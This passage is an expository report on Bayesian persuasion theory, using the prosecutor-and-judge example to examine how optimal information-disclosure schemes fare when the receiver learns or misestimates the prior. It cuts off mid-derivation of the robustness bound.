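# Do Optimal Persuasion Schemes Stay Good When the Receiver Learns the Prior from Data?

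## What is a persuasion scheme, and what must the receiver know for it to work?

Bayesian persuasion is a model in game theory of how one party, the sender, can change the decision of another, the receiver, by choosing what information the receiver will see. The sender cannot pay, threaten or lie, and can only choose the rule that turns facts into messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) gave the model its standard form in *Bayesian Persuasion* and applied it to settings such as courts and lobbying. In more recent work the sender is often an online platform that recommends products or content to its users.

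The *state* is a fact that matters to both the sender and the receiver but that the receiver does not see, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The *prior* is the probability distribution over states before any message arrives. When beliefs about this distribution may be wrong, the *true prior* is the distribution from which states actually come. A *scheme* gives the probability of each message in each state, and the sender commits to it before learning the state. Economists also call a scheme a signal, signalling scheme or experiment. After seeing a message, the receiver updates the prior to a *posterior* and takes the action that looks best under it.

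We can compute the sender's best scheme from the prior and both parties' payoffs if we assume the receiver also knows the prior. Most real receivers have to estimate it, and some never get it right, so it matters how well a scheme designed for a receiver who knows the prior works on them. A courtroom example shows where problems might start.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge must convict or acquit. She gets a payoff of 1 for the just verdict and 0 for the unjust one, so she is willing to convict when her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction, just or unjust. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's scheme is his choice of investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order), and the law obliges him to report the full outcome.

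With no investigation at all, the judge acquits everyone, since 0.3 is below 0.5. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with something deliberately blunter. Suppose the investigation always returns the report G, for "guilty", when the defendant is guilty, and also returns G with probability $x$ when the defendant is innocent. By Bayes' rule the judge's posterior after G is

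$$\Pr(\text{guilty} \mid G) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times x}.$$

The judge's posterior after a G is at least 0.5 exactly when $0.7x \le 0.3$, or $x \le 3/7$. The conviction rate, $0.3 + 0.7x$, rises with $x$, so the prosecutor chooses the largest value that satisfies this condition, $x = 3/7$. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, and the investigation reports G for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. Half of the 60 defendants with a G are guilty, so the judge's posterior is 0.5 and she convicts all 60. The conviction rate is 0.6, double the rate under full disclosure.

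The judge convicts 60% of defendants without being deceived. She knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. This is possible because Bayes' rule requires only that her posteriors average out to the prior, as they do here: $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can bring about any distribution of posteriors whose average is the prior.

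The posteriors must average to the prior, so raising the posterior in some cases means lowering it in others. A posterior of 0.4 does not lead to a conviction, and a posterior of 0.9 leads to the same conviction as 0.5 while forcing lower posteriors elsewhere. The prosecutor therefore sets the posterior at exactly 0.5 for every conviction and 0 for every acquittal. For any prior $p$ below one half, this gives a conviction rate of $2p$, with a share $p/(1-p)$ of the innocent reported as guilty.

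The judge is therefore indifferent between convicting and acquitting when she convicts. If she strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could do better by reporting a few more innocent people as guilty, and she would still convict. She also gains nothing from the scheme, because her verdicts are correct 70% of the time, as they would be if she acquitted everyone. With full disclosure, they would always be correct.

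The judge is indifferent after G, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks the tie in the sender's favour. This assumption matters little when the prior is known. If the prosecutor lowered $x$ from 3/7 (about 0.429) to 0.42, the posterior after G would be about 0.505, the judge would strictly prefer to convict, and the conviction rate would fall only from 0.6 to 0.594. The *decision boundary* is the set of beliefs at which the receiver is indifferent between two actions, here just 0.5. The *margin* is how far a posterior lies inside the region where the recommended action is best. Under the prosecutor's optimal scheme, the posterior after G has a margin of zero, so a judge who put the rate of guilt even slightly below 0.3 would acquit on every report.

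### The general problem

Even with more states and actions, the sender loses nothing by using only messages that recommend an action. If two messages lead the receiver to the same action, the sender can merge them. The posterior after the merged message is a weighted average of the two original posteriors, and an action that was best at both is still best at the average.

Write $\mu(\omega)$ for the prior probability of state $\omega$, $\pi(a \mid \omega)$ for the probability that the scheme recommends action $a$ in that state, $v$ for the sender's payoff and $u$ for the receiver's. Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, set out the sender's problem as a linear program, which in this notation is to choose $\pi$ so as to maximise

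$$\sum_{\omega}\sum_{a} \mu(\omega)\,\pi(a \mid \omega)\,v(a,\omega)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{\omega} \mu(\omega)\,\pi(a \mid \omega)\,\bigl[u(a,\omega) - u(a',\omega)\bigr] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every pair of actions } a, a',$$

with the probabilities in each state adding up to 1. The inequality is Bayes' rule with the denominator cleared away. Dividing it by the total probability of recommending $a$ turns it into the statement that a receiver who has just heard "take $a$" expects at least as much from $a$ as from $a'$. A scheme that satisfies all these constraints is *persuasive* (or obedient) for the prior $\mu$. The best value the sender can reach is the *known-prior optimum*.

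In the courtroom example, let $y$ be the probability of recommending conviction when the defendant is guilty, and $x$ the probability when the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor maximises $0.3y + 0.7x$. The constraint on "convict" is $0.3y - 0.7x \ge 0$, and the constraint on "acquit" is $0.7(1-x) - 0.3(1-y) \ge 0$. The solution is $y = 1$, $x = 3/7$, where the first constraint holds with equality and the second holds strictly.

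That equality is typical. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, except in special cases that a tiny change in payoffs would remove, if the sender gains from persuasion, the receiver is indifferent between two actions after any optimal message that leaves every state possible. Beliefs that make the receiver indifferent are very rare among those a receiver might hold, but an optimal scheme is designed to produce them.

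The prior $\mu$ appears in both the objective and the constraints of this program. In the objective, it is how often each state really occurs, which determines how often the sender receives a payoff. In the constraints, it is what the receiver believes, which determines whether the receiver follows the message's recommendation. Kamenica and Gentzkow can use one symbol for both because they assume that the sender and receiver share a correct prior. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) separates the two, using the true distribution in the sender's expected payoff and the receiver's subjective prior in the formula for the posterior.

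An error in the prior can do more harm in the constraints than in the objective. The error is usually measured by the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each state. Priors of 0.30 and 0.28 for guilt are 0.04 apart, because the probabilities of guilt and innocence each differ by 0.02. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the receiver's actions do not change, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the objective changes the value of a scheme by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound does not hold for an error in the constraints, because even a small one can move the receiver across a decision boundary and change the action taken.

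### What the receiver has to know

For the scheme to work as computed, the receiver must know the prior, the scheme, and its own payoffs, and must apply Bayes' rule correctly.

In some settings, the scheme is public. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the examples of drug trials, whose designs are submitted to the regulator before any data are collected, and schools with a fixed grading policy. For prosecutors, they cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruling that requires the prosecution to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused.

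The judge must know the prior as well as the scheme. Under the prosecutor's investigation, a report of G is 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The scheme supplies only this ratio, which the judge has to multiply by her prior odds of guilt. At a prior of 0.3, the prior odds are 3 to 7, so the posterior odds are even. After the same report, the probability of guilt is about 0.21 if the prior is 0.1 and about 0.78 if the prior is 0.6.

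Payoffs determine the decision boundary. A judge who thought it twice as bad to convict an innocent person as to free a guilty one would convict only if the posterior probability of guilt were at least 2/3, so the prosecutor could get a conviction at most 45% of the time. Most work on learning receivers assumes that both sides know these payoffs and studies uncertainty about other things.

The receiver must also update by Bayes' rule, a requirement that is easy to overlook because economists rarely drop it. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a receiver who knows both the prior $\mu$ and the scheme but underweights evidence. If the correct posterior is $\nu$, this receiver acts on $\alpha\nu + (1-\alpha)\mu$, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the judge has $\alpha = 0.7$, a report that should raise her belief in guilt to 0.5 raises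 it only to 0.44, and she acquits. To get a conviction, the prosecutor now needs a correct posterior of about 0.59, which limits his conviction rate to about 51%. If $\alpha$ is below 2/7, even proof of guilt will not move her belief past one half. More data about defendants would not correct her error, because she already knows the prior.

The judge doesn't strictly need to know both the prior and the scheme. To decide, she needs only the share of guilty people among defendants with a G. She can calculate this number from the prior and the scheme, or find it another way, such as by looking up how earlier G cases turned out. She could even do without the number if she had learned from long experience which verdict tends to go well after a G. "A receiver who learns" can therefore mean very different things.

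### Four receivers who fall short

One kind of receiver knows the scheme and estimates the prior from data on states. For example, a new judge might know how the investigation works and use old case files to find the share of past defendants who were guilty. That share is her *learned prior*, which she uses in Bayes' rule as if it were the true prior. If the true share is 30%, her estimate will typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points with 100 files and about half a point with 10,000. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of files, and the estimate is almost never exactly right.

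In other cases, the receiver's prior stays wrong. Li and Lin's receiver holds a fixed subjective belief, which they suggest interpreting as the end point of learning with a misspecified model. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, describe a receiver who knows how each of two features of the state is distributed but ignores the dependence between them. No amount of additional data on each feature separately would correct this belief.

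In a related case, studied by Alonso and Câmara (2016) in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, the sender and receiver know that they hold different priors but agree on how likely each outcome of the experiment is in each state. Alonso and Câmara do not say that either party is mistaken. They mention missing historical records as one source of such disagreement. Better records could then bring the two priors closer together, so the distinction between a wrong prior and an underinformed one is not always clear.

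A receiver may also know neither the prior nor the scheme, and have to learn what messages mean from past cases. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025), the sender chooses a scheme in private, and the receiver sees only a sample of past states paired with their messages. In the simplest version, the receiver counts cases: if 12 earlier defendants had a G and 7 of them were guilty, the receiver takes a G to mean a 7/12 probability of guilt. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025), the counts build up over repeated rounds, and the receiver learns the true state at the end of each round.

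This receiver can closely resemble the judge with the old files, but the sender affects how well it learns. If the scheme seldom sends a message, the receiver has few past cases of that message to count, whereas the judge's files on guilt don't depend on the prosecutor's scheme. Sood and Best argue that the exact indifference in Kamenica and Gentzkow's solution comes from two assumptions, a sophisticated receiver and a public scheme, and they remove both.

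In the remaining case, which is the furthest from the original model, the receiver learns by trial and error. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, have the receiver play many rounds and choose its response to each message based on past results. The sender does not commit to a scheme and may change it from round to round. The receiver need never form a posterior. Lin and Chen assume only that it is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed response to each message in hindsight goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. A stricter condition, *no-swap-regret*, also rules out any gain in hindsight from replacing one action with another every time the receiver took it in response to a given message. Which condition the receiver satisfies affects how far a sender can exploit it by changing the scheme between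 rounds.

### When the sender is the one who does not know

The sender may not know the prior either, and papers use the phrase "unknown prior" for several very different situations. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) reverses the courtroom example so that the experienced judge knows what share of defendants are guilty, while the new prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of them. If every earlier prosecutor was trying to maximise convictions, half of the convicted were guilty and the prior is 20%. If every earlier prosecutor wanted as many acquittals as possible, all of the convicted and half of the acquitted were guilty, and the prior is 70%. A cautious prosecutor plans for a prior of 20% and recommends convicting all of the guilty and a quarter of the innocent, which guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40% whichever prior is true.

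Li and Lin (2024), in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, likewise assume that receivers know the true prior. The sender does not know it but learns about it over time from the receivers' actions. In Zu and colleagues' model, neither side knows the prior and only the sender observes the states as they occur, so the sender cannot learn about the prior from the receiver's actions. Kosterina studies a sender who does not know what the receiver believes and plans for the worst belief in a given set.

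Two measures of performance are useful for models in which one side learns over time. The sender's *regret* is the total amount by which its payoff over a number of rounds falls short of the known-prior optimum. A prosecutor who always disclosed everything would lose 0.3 convictions per case in expectation, so his regret would reach 30 after 100 cases and keep rising at the same rate. If he learned successfully, his loss per case would fall towards zero. *Sample complexity* is the number of observations needed to come within a stated distance of the optimum. An observation is a past defendant for the judge with the old files, but a past defendant together with the report for a judge learning what reports mean, so samples of the same size can provide very different amounts of knowledge.

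## What happens to the optimal scheme when the receiver's estimate of the prior is slightly off?

Suppose the judge knows the investigation and learns her prior from $n$ old case files, in which a share $q$ of the defendants were guilty. The true rate is still 0.3. The prosecutor knows the true rate and $n$, but he has not seen what is in the files. The calculation below is new to this report and uses only Bayes' rule and the normal approximation to the binomial distribution.

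### The 3/7 scheme with a learned prior

If the investigation returns G for every guilty defendant and for a share $x$ of the innocent, the judge convicts on a G when $q \ge (1-q)x$, or equivalently $q \ge x/(1+x)$. At the prosecutor's optimal $x = 3/7$, this threshold is exactly 0.3. She therefore convicts on a G if at least 30% of the defendants in her files were guilty, and otherwise acquits everyone.

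The judge's estimate of the prior centres on 0.3, so it is below 0.3 about half the time, and then she never convicts. Otherwise she convicts with probability 0.6. The average conviction rate is therefore about 0.30, which the prosecutor could also get by disclosing everything.

More files don't help him. They shrink her typical error, but an estimate that is too low by a hundredth of a point costs him as much as one that is too low by ten points. (Small samples are slightly kinder. With 100 files there is a 9% chance that exactly 30 defendants were guilty, and if the judge convicts in that case the average is 0.32.)

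Allowing for sampling error wouldn't help the judge either. Her decision in a single case depends only on her average belief about the rate of guilt, so her uncertainty around that average doesn't affect it. If she began by thinking every rate equally likely and found $k$ guilty defendants in her $n$ files, she would estimate the rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ instead of $k/n$, and her estimate would still be below 0.3 about half the time.

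The prosecutor loses half his convictions this way, but the judge is no worse off, because the 3/7 scheme never benefited her. She therefore has no reason to look for more files.

### Leaving a margin

The prosecutor can protect himself by reporting fewer innocent people as guilty. The correct posterior after a G then lies above 0.5, and the judge still convicts if her estimate is a little low. Write $t = x/(1+x)$ for the lowest estimate at which she convicts on a G. The expected conviction rate is

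$$\left(0.3 + 0.7\,\frac{t}{1-t}\right) \times \Pr(q \ge t).$$

The bracket is the share of defendants who get a G, and the probability is the chance that the judge acts on it. A lower $t$ means fewer Gs and a judge who is more likely to believe them. The best compromise depends on how many files she has:

| Case files | Share of innocent reported as guilty | Correct posterior after a G | Chance the judge convicts on a G | Conviction rate |
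|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 98.7% | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 99.6% | 0.58 |

Using more messages would not improve on these figures. If the prosecutor split G into several reports, each with its own ratio of innocent to guilty defendants, his conviction rate would be a weighted average of the rates each ratio would achieve if used alone, so it could not exceed the highest of them.

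How fast does the loss shrink? Let $d = 0.3 - t$ be the distance by which the judge's estimate can fall below the truth before she stops convicting. For small $d$, the prosecutor gives up about $10d/7$ in Gs that he no longer sends. He also loses the whole 0.6 whenever the estimate falls by more than $d$. With $\sigma = \sqrt{0.21/n}$ for the standard error of $q$ and $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the total loss is roughly

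$$\tfrac{10}{7}\,d + 0.6\,\Phi(-d/\sigma).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $d = \sigma\sqrt{\ln(0.134\,n)}$, which is 1.6 standard errors with 100 files, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.7 with 10,000. At this $d$, most of the loss comes from the missing Gs, and the share from the judge's disbelief shrinks as the number of files grows, so the total loss is of order $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$. Increasing the number of files from 100 to 10,000 cuts the loss from 0.12 to 0.02.

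The logarithm appears because the prosecutor's conviction rate approaches 0.6 only if he shrinks $d$ to zero more slowly than the standard error shrinks. If he kept $d$ at one standard error, the judge would disbelieve him 16% of the time however many files she had, and his conviction rate would level off near 0.50. If he fixed $x$ at 0.35, she would eventually always believe him, but the rate would level off at 0.545.

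The judge benefits because the prosecutor, unsure of her estimate, has to send her better evidence. With 100 files, her verdicts are right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% under the original scheme.

### A prosecutor who can see the estimate

Suppose instead that the prosecutor sees the judge's estimate $q$ before he chooses the investigation. He reports a share $q/(1-q)$ of the innocent as guilty, which leaves the judge exactly indifferent given her estimate, and she always convicts on a G. His conviction rate is 53% if her estimate is 0.25 and 68% if it is 0.35. Averaged over her sampling error, his rate is about 60% for every sample size in the table. With 100 files it is slightly higher, at 60.4%, because he gains more when she overestimates than he loses when she underestimates.

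The judge's estimation error is the same whether or not the prosecutor can see her estimate. With 100 files, he gets 0.60 if he can see it and at most 0.48 if he can't, so his entire loss comes from not knowing what she believes. Seeing the estimate also lets him exploit it, and her verdicts are then right 69.6% of the time, slightly less often than if she ignored every report and acquitted everyone.

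### A fragile scheme and a robust value

If the sender keeps the 3/7 scheme as the receiver's prior $q$ varies, the payoff is 0 when $q$ is below 0.3 and 0.6 otherwise. If the sender instead uses the best scheme for each $q$, the payoff is $0.3 + 0.7q/(1-q)$ for $q$ below one half and has no jump at any $q$. At $q = 0.29$, the 3/7 scheme earns 0 and the best scheme earns 0.586.

Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) prove general versions of both facts in *Information Design with Large Language Models*. In their model, the sender can shift the receiver's prior through the wording of a message, such as an advertising slogan, and uses a language model to predict what prior each wording will produce. That prediction may be slightly wrong, so they need to know what effect a small error has.

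For any fixed scheme that sends some message with positive probability in every state, if both parties' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the sender's payoff jumps at some receiver prior. In the paper's example, a prosecutor recommends convicting all guilty defendants and half of the innocent ones. (The paper's text swaps the two states, but its numbers fit this version.) A judge who estimates the rate of guilt at 0.33 never convicts, while one who estimates it at 1/3 convicts 66% of the time.

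The theorem doesn't specify the jump's location. For an arbitrary scheme, the jump may be far from any prior the receiver is likely to hold, in which case it does no harm. But the optimal scheme has zero margin, so its jump is exactly at the true prior. Li and Lin point out in *Information Design with Unknown Prior* that the sender's payoff can be arbitrarily low just beyond the jump.

Dütting and colleagues prove that the sender's value from the optimal scheme is locally Lipschitz in the receiver's prior, meaning that near any prior that gives every state positive probability, the value changes by at most a constant times the change in the prior. In the courtroom example, that constant is about 10/7 near a prior of 0.3, with the change measured in the probability of guilt. Their proof takes the scheme that is optimal for one prior and alters it slightly so that it is persuasive for every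 nearby prior. The alteration works only if each of the receiver's actions is strictly best at some belief. Zu and colleagues show that, for a given game, the sender's loss from this alteration grows at most in proportion to the size of the error it guards against.

### When the optimal scheme is safe as it stands

Some schemes need no change. Zu and colleagues note that always recommending the receiver's best action in the realised state is persuasive under any prior. After hearing "take $a$", the receiver knows that the state is one in which $a$ is best, and no reweighting of those states can make another action better. Full disclosure works for the same reason. It would halve the prosecutor's convictions, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it is optimal for any sender whose payoff is convex in the receiver's beliefs, such as a prosecutor who wanted only just verdicts.

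At the other extreme, the best scheme may be to reveal nothing. If 60% of defendants were guilty, the judge would convict everyone by default and the prosecutor would have no reason to investigate. The judge's belief would be 0.1 above the threshold for conviction without the prosecutor having to build in a margin. With 100 files, the judge's estimate would fall below one half about 2% of the time, and with 1,000 files it almost never would. More data help a lot here because the true prior is a fixed distance from the threshold.

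A scheme is also safe if the receiver's response has no jumps. For example, if a judge sets a fine that rises smoothly with the probability of guilt, a small error in her prior changes the fine only slightly.

Dütting and colleagues show that the sender loses little from a small error in the prior if the receiver follows any recommendation that is close to optimal for the receiver. Under the 3/7 scheme, a judge who estimates the rate of guilt at 0.28 thinks a defendant with a G is guilty with probability 0.476. She therefore believes that convicting is about 5 percentage points less likely to be just than acquitting. If she accepts that difference and convicts anyway, the prosecutor's conviction rate stays at 0.6.

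The direction of the error also matters. In the courtroom, only an underestimate hurts the prosecutor, because a judge who overestimates how common guilt is will be even more willing to convict on a G. This is why the prosecutor in Rosenthal's reversed example could play safe by planning for the lowest plausible prior. The same approach fails with two actions and more than two states. The plausible priors then can't all be ranked from bad to good, and a scheme that is optimal for one of the worst candidates is suboptimal for all the others. A sender who faces a learned prior over many states has the same difficulty, because the estimate can err in many directions.

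### Ties and uncertain preferences

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, drop the assumption that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants, and examine when that assumption matters. Building on an earlier result by Wu, they show that the sender's possible equilibrium payoffs fill an interval. It runs from the most the sender can secure against a receiver who breaks every tie against the sender up to the known-prior optimum. In the original courtroom example, both endpoints equal 0.6, because the prosecutor can set $x$ just below 3/7 and leave no tie to break.

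The sender's payoffs under favourable and unfavourable tie-breaking can also be far apart. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, the judge can convict with either life imprisonment or the death penalty, and she is always indifferent between the two. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence, and a quarter of defendants are guilty. With favourable tie-breaking, the usual scheme earns him 0.5. With unfavourable tie-breaking, the same scheme earns him −0.5, and he does best to reveal nothing and get 0. No small adjustment to the scheme can help, because there is no belief at which the judge strictly prefers life imprisonment.

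That is the only kind of obstacle when there are finitely many states and actions and every state has positive prior probability. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that the interval shrinks to a point if every action is the receiver's unique best choice at some belief. The sender breaks ties by moving each posterior slightly towards a belief at which the recommended action is uniquely best. The average of the posteriors then differs slightly from the prior, but the value the sender can secure is continuous in the prior, so correcting the difference lowers the sender's payoff only slightly. They also show that a unique payoff is *generic* in finite games, meaning that the receiver payoffs for which it fails form a set of measure zero.

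Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, connect ties to a kind of ignorance that is closer to a learned prior. Everyone knows the prior, but the receiver's payoff for each action and state is known only to within a small interval, with no probabilities attached. They define four ways in which the known-payoff optimum might survive:

- *Continuity*: if the sender knows the exact payoffs and only an outside analyst doesn't, the analyst's prediction of the sender's value is still nearly right.
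- *Max-min robustness*: a sender who doesn't know the payoffs, and who maximises the worst-case value, still gets close to the optimum.
- *Regret robustness*: the same holds for a sender who minimises the largest possible shortfall against the best scheme for the receiver's actual payoffs.
- *Robustness to tie-breaking*: the sender can get arbitrarily close to the optimum even if the receiver breaks ties unfavourably.

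The main theorems show that a game with finitely many states and actions has either all four properties or none. It has all four exactly when some optimal scheme uses only *non-critical* posteriors. At such a posterior, at least one of the sender's favorites among the receiver's best actions meets two conditions. First, it is optimal for the receiver over a region of beliefs with the full dimension of the belief space (with two states, an interval rather than a single point). Second, if another action gives the receiver the same payoff in every state, the sender is indifferent between the two actions at that posterior. Together with the genericity result of Lipnowski and colleagues, this implies that persuasion is generically robust in all four senses.

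In their example of failure, a job candidate is qualified with probability 0.5. The recruiter can reject the candidate, offer a short contract or offer a long one, which are worth 0, 0.1 and 1 to the candidate. If the recruiter values the two contracts equally for a qualified candidate, full disclosure gives the candidate 0.5. If the long contract is worth even slightly less to the recruiter than the short one, the recruiter never offers it and the candidate gets less than 0.1. A max-min candidate therefore aims for the short contract. This strategy forgoes at least 0.4 if the long contract was available, so a regret-minimising candidate would not choose it.

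### From uncertain preferences to an uncertain prior

A receiver with known preferences but a wrong prior $q(\omega)$ acts exactly like one with the true prior $\mu(\omega)$ and payoffs rescaled by $q(\omega)/\mu(\omega)$, because the constraint that makes a scheme persuasive multiplies the receiver's payoffs in each state by its prior on that state. For instance, a judge who puts the rate of guilt at 0.28 behaves like a correctly informed judge who gets 0.93 for convicting a guilty defendant and 1.03 for acquitting an innocent one.

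So a small error in the prior amounts to a small change in preferences, provided every state has positive probability. In any game that passes the test of Gradwohl and colleagues, a max-min sender who knows only that the receiver's prior is close enough to the true one will therefore get nearly the known-prior optimum. The courtroom game passes even though the 3/7 scheme collapses there, because the test concerns what a cautious sender can achieve, not how a particular scheme performs.

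A scheme can be robust to errors in the prior without being robust to errors in preferences, because errors in the prior can only rescale payoffs within a state, which is a much narrower set of changes than arbitrary errors in preferences. The recruiter's case is an example. After full disclosure, the recruiter knows that the candidate is qualified, whatever the prior was, and values the two contracts equally. As long as the recruiter breaks that tie in the candidate's favour, the candidate still gets 0.5.

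The equivalence of the four notions doesn't carry over either. Gradwohl and colleagues warn that a compromise between two actions can easily make a game non-robust, for instance when a venture fund can invest, lend, or do half of each. Suppose the judge, who learns her prior from past case files, can also convict on a lesser charge, which is worth 0.5 to her whether or not the defendant is guilty. She is willing to choose this verdict only at a posterior of exactly 0.5, and it is the only verdict the prosecutor wants. If he can see her estimate, he can bring her to exactly 0.5 and gets his verdict in about 60% of cases, so his value changes smoothly with her prior. If he can't see it, his best guess is that exactly 30% of the defendants in her files were guilty. With 100 files, that guess is right 9% of the time and he gets the lesser verdict in about 5% of cases. With 10,000 files, he gets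 it in only about 0.5%, because there are more possible estimates and he is less likely to guess the right one.

Games like this have measure zero in the space of all payoffs, but Gradwohl and colleagues doubt that this should reassure economists much, because payoffs aren't drawn at random and institutions create such ties. In their example, a gatekeeper can approve an application, deny it or forward it to a second official. The gatekeeper's superiors punish wrongful approvals but overlook wrongful denials, so the gatekeeper approves only when certain, which recreates the recruiter's case. They also show that, for any given tolerance in the sender's value, no single level of accuracy about the receiver's payoffs is enough for all robust games.

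## What does it cost to make a scheme safe for every nearby prior?

The prosecutor could guard against the judge's estimation error by adjusting a single number. With more states and actions, that is no longer enough, because a posterior may lie close to several decision boundaries at once. For the general case, Zu and colleagues look for a single scheme that is persuasive for every prior within a given distance of the true one, and they bound how much the sender loses by using it.

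### Defining the cost

Write $V(\mu,\pi)$ for the sender's expected payoff from scheme $\pi$ when states follow the prior $\mu$ and the receiver obeys every recommendation. Let $\text{Pers}(\mu)$ be the set of schemes that are persuasive for $\mu$, and $\text{Pers}(B)$ the set of schemes that are persuasive for every prior in a set $B$. The cost of robust persuasion is

$$\text{Gap}(\mu,B) = \max_{\pi\in\text{Pers}(\mu)} V(\mu,\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi\in\text{Pers}(B)} V(\mu,\pi).$$

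The first term is the known-prior optimum. The second is the best the sender can do with a scheme that works on every receiver whose prior lies in $B$. States are drawn from $\mu$ in both terms, so only the receiver's beliefs vary. The set of most interest is $B(\mu,\varepsilon)$, the set of all priors within $\ell_1$ distance $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$.

In the courtroom example, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means the judge may believe the rate of guilt is anywhere from 0.295 to 0.305. A judge who believes it is 0.295 is the hardest to convince. To convince her, the prosecutor lowers the share of innocent defendants reported as guilty from 0.429 to 0.418. The conviction rate then falls from 0.600 to 0.593, so the Gap is 0.007.

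Finding the best safe scheme is no harder in principle than finding the ordinary optimum. The sender solves the same linear program, with one copy of the persuasiveness constraints for each corner of $B(\mu,\varepsilon)$. These constraints are linear in the prior, so a scheme that satisfies them at the corners satisfies them everywhere inside. Each corner is $\mu$ with $\varepsilon/2$ of probability moved from one state to another, so with $|\Omega|$ states there are at most $|\Omega|(|\Omega|-1)$ corners.

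Zu and colleagues have in mind online platforms where users learn from reviews how good a channel's content tends to be. If a user started with no opinion and saw the quality of every past item, their belief would equal the observed frequencies, and the platform could design its scheme for that belief. But many users leave no review, and a typical reader looks at only some of the reviews, so beliefs lie near the observed frequencies without matching them. A scheme that is persuasive for every belief near those frequencies works on all these users, and the platform does not need to know what each of them has read.

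The sender's loss persists unless the neighbourhood of priors shrinks as data accumulate. An example in Zu and colleagues' appendix is equivalent to the case of a prosecutor who knows only that the rate of guilt is between 1/4 and 3/4. A scheme that is persuasive over the whole range can report at most a third of innocent defendants as guilty. If the true rate is 1/2, this scheme convicts 2/3 of defendants, whereas a judge who knew the rate would convict everyone. Past cases can make a rate of 1/4 very unlikely but can't exclude it, so a prosecutor who insists on certainty keeps losing a third of the possible convictions, however many cases he sees. Zu and colleagues instead let the sender accept a small probability that the true prior lies outside the neighbourhood.

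### An upper bound

The bound needs two conditions. For each of the receiver's actions, the region of beliefs where that action is optimal must contain an $\ell_1$-ball of radius $D$, and every state must have probability at least $p_0 > 0$. Then, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{Gap}(\mu,B(\mu,\varepsilon)) \le \frac{4\varepsilon}{p_0^2 D}.$$

In the courtroom, $p_0$ is 0.3. Convicting is optimal for beliefs in guilt from 0.5 to 1, and the largest ball in that interval is centred at 0.75 and extends 0.25 each way. A change of 0.25 in the probability of guilt is an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.5, so $D = 0.5$. The bound is therefore about $89\varepsilon$, but the prosecutor actually loses about $0.71\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The bound exceeds 1, the most the prosecutor could lose, unless the judge's estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true prior.

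### How to build a safe scheme

The proof alters an optimal scheme. Suppose the original scheme recommends action $a$ with total probability $w_a$, and this recommendation leads to the posterior $\mu_a$. Let $\eta_a$ be the centre of the ball inside the region for $a$. The courtroom example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ shows each step in numbers.

**Tilt each posterior inwards.** Replace $\mu_a$ by

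$$\xi_a = (1-\delta)\,\mu_a + \delta\,\eta_a, \qquad \delta = \frac{2\varepsilon}{p_0 D}.$$

The region for $a$ is convex, so it now contains a ball of radius $\delta D$ around $\xi_a$. In the courtroom example, $\delta$ is 2/15. The posterior after "convict" moves from 0.5 to 0.533, and the posterior after "acquit" from 0 to 0.033.

In the courtroom, the tilted posteriors average to 0.333 instead of the prior of 0.3. The sender restores the average by sometimes revealing the state outright. Here, the prosecutor reveals that 10% of defendants are innocent, since $0.9 \times 0.333 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.3$. In general, the sender uses the tilted posteriors with probability $\rho$ and full revelation with probability $1-\rho$, choosing which states to reveal so that the average returns to $\mu$. Tilting moves the average by at most $2\delta$, and there is room to move at least $2p_0$ in the opposite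 direction before some state's probability reaches zero, so $\rho$ can be at least $p_0/(p_0+\delta)$.

Out of 1,000 defendants, the new scheme recommends convicting 288 guilty and 252 innocent ones. It recommends acquitting 12 guilty and 348 innocent ones, and it reveals the innocence of the remaining 100.

If the receiver's prior is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, the posterior after the message "take $a$" is within $2\varepsilon/p_0$ of $\xi_a$. This bound equals $\delta D$, so the posterior is still in the region for $a$ and the receiver obeys. A message that reveals the state works under any prior that gives the state positive probability.

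The factor $1/p_0$ appears because evidence for a rare state magnifies errors in its prior probability. A message that raises the probability of a state from 0.01 to 0.5 would raise it from 0.005 to only 0.33, so a gap of half a percentage point between the priors becomes 17 points between the posteriors.

**Bound the loss.** The sender uses the tilted posteriors with probability $\rho$, and they keep at least a share $1-\delta$ of the original value. The loss is therefore at most

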